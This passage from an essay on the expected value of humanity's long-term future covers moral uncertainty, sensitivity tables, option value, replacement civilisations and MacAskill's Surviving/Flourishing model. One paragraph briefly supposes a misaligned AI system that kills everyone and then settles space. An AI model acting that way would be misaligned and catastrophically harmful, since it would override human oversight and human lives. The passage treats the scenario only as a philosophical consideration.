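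Someone who is unsure whether to be reckless or timid may end up reckless. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who handles uncertainty about value with expected utility theory, and who prefers one option to another whenever every theory she finds possible ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one of those functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, barring an exact cancellation, so even a tiny credence in a reckless theory makes her reckless. She could avoid this by following only the theory she finds most likely, but she would then ignore every other theory, including one she thought almost as likely.

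## Combining the estimates, and what they imply for choice

In the worked example, agents devote 2% of resources to creating value and 0.1% to creating disvalue, and the average value per unit of resources is 18.0. This assumes that dolorium is only as bad as hedonium is good, and that altruists always produce what they aim at. If the worst outcomes count five times as heavily, the total falls to 14.0. If instead only a quarter of the resources aimed at the good hit their target and the rest yield nothing, it falls to 3.0. Neither doubt makes the total negative alone, but together they give

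0.25 × 20 − 5 × 1 − 0.98 = −0.98

| Weight on the worst outcomes | All good-directed resources succeed | Half succeed | A quarter succeed | A tenth succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 17.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| 10 | 9.0 | −1.0 | −6.0 | −9.0 |

The doubts reinforce each other because they multiply. Ignoring side effects, the total is positive if the altruists' advantage in resources, times the share of their resources that succeeds, exceeds the weight on the worst outcomes. The advantage here is 20. Suppose the worst outcomes count three times as heavily, a third of good-directed resources succeed, and malicious agents control three times as many resources as we assumed. Any two of these changes leave the total positive, but all three reduce it to about −3.3. Showing that each objection is too weak to change the sign on its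 own therefore doesn't show that the total is positive.

Errors in the other direction also multiply. If altruists controlled 10% of resources instead of 2%, the total would be about 19, even with a weight of five and a 25% success rate.

We can also assign each doubt a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. If we give each of the first two a 50% chance of being right and treat them as independent, there is a 25% chance that the total is negative, but the expected total is still 8.5. If the two doubts are either both right or both wrong, the chance of a negative total rises to 50% and the expected total stays the same. This expected total treats a unit of hedonium as equally valuable on both moral views, and a different common unit would change it.

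### Overall estimates of the sign

Few people have published an overall judgment, and their methods differ greatly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz weighed several arguments informally. They conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most welfare-based views, though not an overwhelming majority, and negative expected value only on views that focus fairly strongly on disvalue.

They are more confident that it is good to reduce extinction risks other than those from AI, partly because preventing pandemics and nuclear wars also prevents catastrophes that humanity would survive, perhaps with worse values and less cooperation. By their rough estimate, the long-term benefit of preventing such catastrophes is about half that of preventing extinction. They acknowledge that Christiano would expect a rebuilt civilisation to recover most of what was lost, which would make this benefit much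 smaller.

Jacy Anthis tries to be more systematic. He lists 23 arguments, of which six favour a positive expected value, six favour a negative one, and eleven could go either way. He then scores each argument for its weight as evidence and combines the scores by several methods, using both his own estimates and other people's. The result is highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive.

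These percentages describe how often a method of combining scores gives each result, so they are not probabilities that the future will be bad. Many of the arguments overlap, which makes it easy to count the same evidence twice, as Anthis warns. A sum of scores also differs from an expected value. The possibility of hedonium may be weak evidence about the typical future and still determine the expected value, because so much value is at stake if it happens.

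In 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held an "Existential Choices" debate week on whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of our extinction than to increase the value of futures in which we survive. The comments in its *Discussion Thread* range from the view that the far future is negative on average to the view that it is positive, though not robustly so. One participant had "genuinely no idea", which another called the most honest answer.

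Votes on this question don't measure how many people are optimists. Several participants favoured work on extinction because they doubted that anyone could improve the far future in other ways, and one put more weight on improving the future because he thought few people were working on it. Participants also disagreed about what counted as extinction. The organisers defined "our" as all intelligent life originating on Earth, so an AI system that killed everyone and then settled space might not count as extinction.

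Perhaps we should not try to estimate whether the future's net value is positive or negative. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025), an unreviewed preprint, distinguishes two degrees of ignorance about this value. On the strong version, we know nothing about it, and our evidence for a good future exactly balances our evidence for a bad one. On the weak version, we are ignorant enough that we should adjust our calculations.

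The evidence comes mostly from studies of forecasting. Philip Tetlock studied experts' political and economic predictions for 20 years and found that their accuracy fell towards chance by about five years ahead. Population and climate projections rarely extend much beyond a century. Yet estimates of the value of preventing extinction often assume that people will have good lives for between 100 million and 10 billion years.

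This is good evidence against extending present trends that far, but it doesn't establish the strong version, because we can be unable to predict something without having perfectly balanced evidence about it. The intention asymmetry doesn't depend on any trend, and if it is even slight evidence for a good future, the evidence is no longer balanced.

How much a slight imbalance matters depends on how many people there will be. Kruus quotes an estimate by the philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill that assumes 10¹⁴ future lives, on average clearly good. Reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a million future lives, and would save an expected 80 of the eight billion people alive today. So the future would matter more than the present even if we expected the average future life to be worth only a ten-thousandth of a good one. With eight trillion future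 lives, the average would have to be about a thousandth. If the average were equally far below zero, the negative value of the future lives would outweigh the 80 lives saved.

Nobody could defend an estimate of the average that is precise to one part in ten thousand. Someone who thinks the good and bad futures cancel out still has a reason to prevent extinction, because it would kill everyone alive. But Kruus finds that on the strong version of this view, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

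### Extinction and replacement civilisations

The value of preventing extinction also depends on whether another species or extraterrestrials would settle space if humans died out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such civilisations to share fewer of our reflected preferences than our descendants would, and therefore to produce a worse ratio of value to disvalue. They think these civilisations would perhaps also produce less of both, since alien goals might be mostly unrelated to ours.

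Suppose a human future would contain *R* times as much value as disvalue, and the two would add up to *M*. A replacement civilisation has a ratio of *rR* and a sum of *aM*, where *r* and *a* lie between 0 and 1. Its net value is then

*aM* × (*rR* − 1)/(*rR* + 1)

The value of preventing extinction is the net value of the human future minus that same value multiplied by *p*, the probability that another civilisation would replace us. Consider a pessimist who expects one unit of value and two of disvalue from a human future, and an optimist who expects the reverse. If *p* is zero, preventing extinction is worth −1 to the pessimist and +1 to the optimist. The table shows the values when *p* and *a* are both one half.

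| The replacement's ratio of value to disvalue, compared with ours | Preventing extinction, for the pessimist | Preventing extinction, for the optimist |
|---|---|---|
| The same | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| Half | −0.55 | 1.00 |
| A quarter | −0.42 | 1.25 |
| Zero | −0.25 | 1.75 |

Taking replacement into account always makes preventing extinction look better to pessimists. For optimists, it can make preventing extinction look better or worse, depending on whether they expect the replacement to be bad or good on balance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that it should make preventing extinction look better to someone evenly split between optimism and pessimism.

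But it doesn't change the pessimist's answer in any row of the table. As DiGiovanni points out, a pessimist should favour preventing extinction only if settlement by others would be more than 1/*p* times as bad as human settlement. With *p* at one half, it would have to be more than twice as bad. He adds that a new species on Earth would need millions of years to develop our technology, so it could reach fewer galaxies than we could, which limits the harm it could do. Some early readers told Brauner and Grosse-Holz that their own reflected preferences would not depend on anything specifically human. For them, *r* would be closer to 1.

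Extinction caused by a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, is a special case because the system would probably settle space itself, making *p* close to 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think settlement guided by human values would be better on nearly every moral view, which gives pessimists a strong reason to work on AI alignment. DiGiovanni tentatively disagrees, finding it plausible that a misaligned system would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. The comparison matters a great deal to pessimists, and Anthis calls it extremely unclear.

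### Option value

A common response to uncertainty about the sign is that we should survive first and decide later. If our descendants find that settling space would be bad, they can refrain, but extinction would leave nobody to choose. This opportunity to make a better-informed choice later is called *option value*.

Leaving the decision about space settlement to our descendants is worth much only if they would decide better than we would. They would need good values, an accurate view of what settlement would be like, the will to act on their conclusion despite economic pressure, and enough coordination to stop anyone from setting out alone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that people who met all these conditions would probably settle space in a fairly good way anyway. In the worst futures, indifferent or malicious agents hold power, and they would not give up settlement for moral reasons.

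They illustrate this with invented numbers. In their example, we are unsure whether we would hold a balanced or a disvalue-focused view on reflection, and whether future agents will be good or indifferent. Good agents have exactly the preferences we would have on reflection. The four combinations are equally likely.

| | Indifferent agents | Good agents | Good agents who can decline to settle space |
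|---|---|---|---|
| Disvalue-focused view | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 | 100 |

Without the option, the expected value is −3.75. With it, good agents decline to settle if the disvalue-focused view is correct, and the expected value rises to −1.25. The option is worth 2.5, but it removes less than a tenth of the expected disvalue. Nearly all the remaining disvalue comes from the −100 outcome, in which nobody in power would want to stop.

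In a separate model, they assume a 90% chance that the future's value lies between −0.9 and 0.9 and estimate the option value at 0.07. If the values follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the ability to avoid every bad future would be worth about 0.22. On these assumptions, our descendants would capture about a third of that value.

*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a master's thesis in philosophy, reaches the same conclusion. It argues that option value exists only where future people are both able and motivated to change course, and that in those cases we would expect the future to go well. Exceptions include a small altruistic group that could stop settlement but could not improve it. But a small group could also gain the ability to end everything and use it when the future looked wonderful.

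Anthis objects that appealing to option value is circular as a reply to someone who doubts that humanity will choose well. He also doubts that the option would stay open, because a civilisation that had sent self-copying probes to other galaxies could not easily call them back. These objections are less damaging if our uncertainty is mainly about ethics. If we cannot tell whether a suffering-focused view is correct, we have good reason to let future people decide as long as we trust them to be wise, but almost no reason if we worry that they will not be altruistic.

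### Improving the future if we survive

MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors. *Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a near-term catastrophe, such as extinction, that would leave the future with almost no value. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if we avoid such a catastrophe, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

If Surviving is 0.8 and Flourishing is 0.1, which is close to his own view, their product is 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise the product to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

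The ratio is very sensitive to the inputs. If Surviving is 0.95 and Flourishing is 0.05, the possible gain from improving Flourishing is 361 times the possible gain from improving Surviving. At 0.99 and 0.01, it is 9,801 times as large. But these ratios assume complete solutions, which nobody can achieve. If Surviving is 0.8 and Flourishing is 0.1, one percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as one percentage point of Surviving. Work on survival could still do more good if a point of Surviving were more than eight times as easy to gain. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against prioritising Flourishing is that it is hard to improve, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly equal in importance.

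He mentions another reason to value work on survival less. A world that avoids extinction only because someone intervenes was probably already dangerous and poorly coordinated, so we should expect its future to be worse than that of an average surviving world.

Bostrom proposed a different rule of thumb, which he called *Maxipok*: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* tests this rule by dividing an action's effect into two parts. If *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* is the expected value of the future without one, an action that changes them to *P*′ and *K*′ adds

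(*P*′ − *P*) × *K* + *P*′ × (*K*′ − *K*)

The first term is the action's *existential impact* and the second is its *trajectory impact*. Suppose a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would make the future 5% less valuable by permanently reducing freedom and moral diversity. If there are no other risks, its existential impact is 0.01 × *K* and its trajectory impact is −0.05 × *K*. Under maxipok, we should establish this government, even though it would lower the future's expected value by 0.04 × *K*.

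Maxipok would be a good rule if futures were *dichotomous*, either very good or nearly worthless, with little in between and no way for us to change that. Forethought considers three possible reasons to believe this. One is that civilisations above some moral threshold might all converge on a near-best form, but one ruled by an immortal dictator need not. Another is that a low upper limit on value might put most surviving futures near the top, but bad futures could still be bad to any degree.

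The third reason, which is closely related to premise 2 of the optimistic argument, is that the best uses of resources may be more than a thousand times as valuable as the average of the other likely uses with positive value. A civilisation would then either find them or achieve almost nothing. Forethought is agnostic about this. People in its informal polls generally said they would not accept a 50% chance of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, but human intuitions may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel.

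Even if the best uses are that much better, different groups may divide up the galaxies. The future could then have anything from almost none to nearly all of the best possible value, depending on what share goes to groups that find those uses. A slight increase in their share would make the future slightly better without preventing any catastrophe. This seems decisive against dichotomy, unless a single power takes control of everything.

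Such a change has to last, however. One participant in the forum's *Discussion Thread* thought extinction might be almost the only event whose effects persist through most of the future. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that decisions made this century could also become permanent, especially decisions about AI, a world government, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space. It suggests making early agreements on these matters expire unless governments renew them.

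### Preventing the worst outcomes

People who give suffering special weight disagree about whether to reduce extinction risk. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote Lukas Gloor's tentative view that reducing it makes vast suffering more likely without enough compensating benefit, though he makes an exception for AI alignment. David Pearce points out that only humans or their successors could end the suffering of wild animals. Brian Tomasik has become less hopeful that preventing catastrophes reduces suffering, and recommends projects that more clearly reduce it.

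The priority that the worst outcomes deserve depends on how heavily we weigh bad against good and on what we can change. In the worked example, preventing anyone from deliberately producing disvalue would add 1 to the total if good and bad count equally, and 5 if bad counts five times as heavily. Raising the altruists' success rate from a quarter to a half would add 5 in both cases. The two changes are therefore equally valuable at a weight of five, and on a lexical view only the first would matter.

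Even with his weight of four to ten, MacAskill suspects that it is generally better to pursue goods that would otherwise be missed. He expects people to create bads less often than they fail to create goods, and he thinks risks of astronomical suffering are hard to reduce. Some specialists in those risks have concluded that they are clueless about how to reduce them, so cluelessness is a problem for pessimists' plans as well as optimists' estimates.

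### What optimists and pessimists can both support

The next table compares the effects of three changes under the assumptions at the start of the section. It assumes an 80% chance of survival and gives extinction a value of zero.

| Assumptions | Total if we survive | Survival one percentage point more likely | A tenth more resources devoted to value | A tenth fewer resources devoted to disvalue |
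|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 18.0 | +0.18 | +1.60 | +0.08 |
| Worst counts five times as heavily | 14.0 | +0.14 | +1.60 | +0.40 |
| A quarter of good-directed resources succeed | 3.0 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.08 |
| Both | −0.98 | −0.01 | +0.40 | +0.40 |

Only the value of survival changes sign. Improving Flourishing is good whether the future is wonderful or terrible, because the improvement is multiplied by the probability of survival, which is never negative. The table leaves out the resources each change would require, so we can't use it to decide which to pursue first.

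This robustness has limits. It requires people to agree on what counts as an improvement, and a hedonist and a believer in objective goods may not. Real policies also have several effects at once. International cooperation might make the future better and humanity more likely to survive, and a firm pessimist would consider the second effect bad. Anyone who thinks the future has no expected value because its tails are too heavy would have to compare whole distributions instead of using the effects in the table.

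Extinction risk reduction is the hardest policy for the two sides to agree on, but its other benefits reduce their disagreement. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even someone with a strongly disvalue-focused view, unusual values and no expectation of changing her mind would find targeted work on extinction risk roughly neutral, because it also prevents lesser catastrophes and promotes cooperation. DiGiovanni replies that someone who mainly wants cooperation should promote it directly.

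DiGiovanni argues strongly that even pessimists who think the expected value of survival is negative should not try to make extinction more likely. Such attempts, especially violent ones, would be counterproductive because they would discredit the cause of reducing suffering. They could also cause catastrophes that fell short of extinction and left the survivors crueller and less cooperative. Altruists have good reasons to cooperate with people who hold other values, and nearly all of those people want humanity to continue. Moral uncertainty and common sense also count against such extreme actions, and a pessimist who turned out to be wrong could never undo the mistake. DiGiovanni recommends that people who disagree about extinction work together on improving the future and preventing its worst forms.
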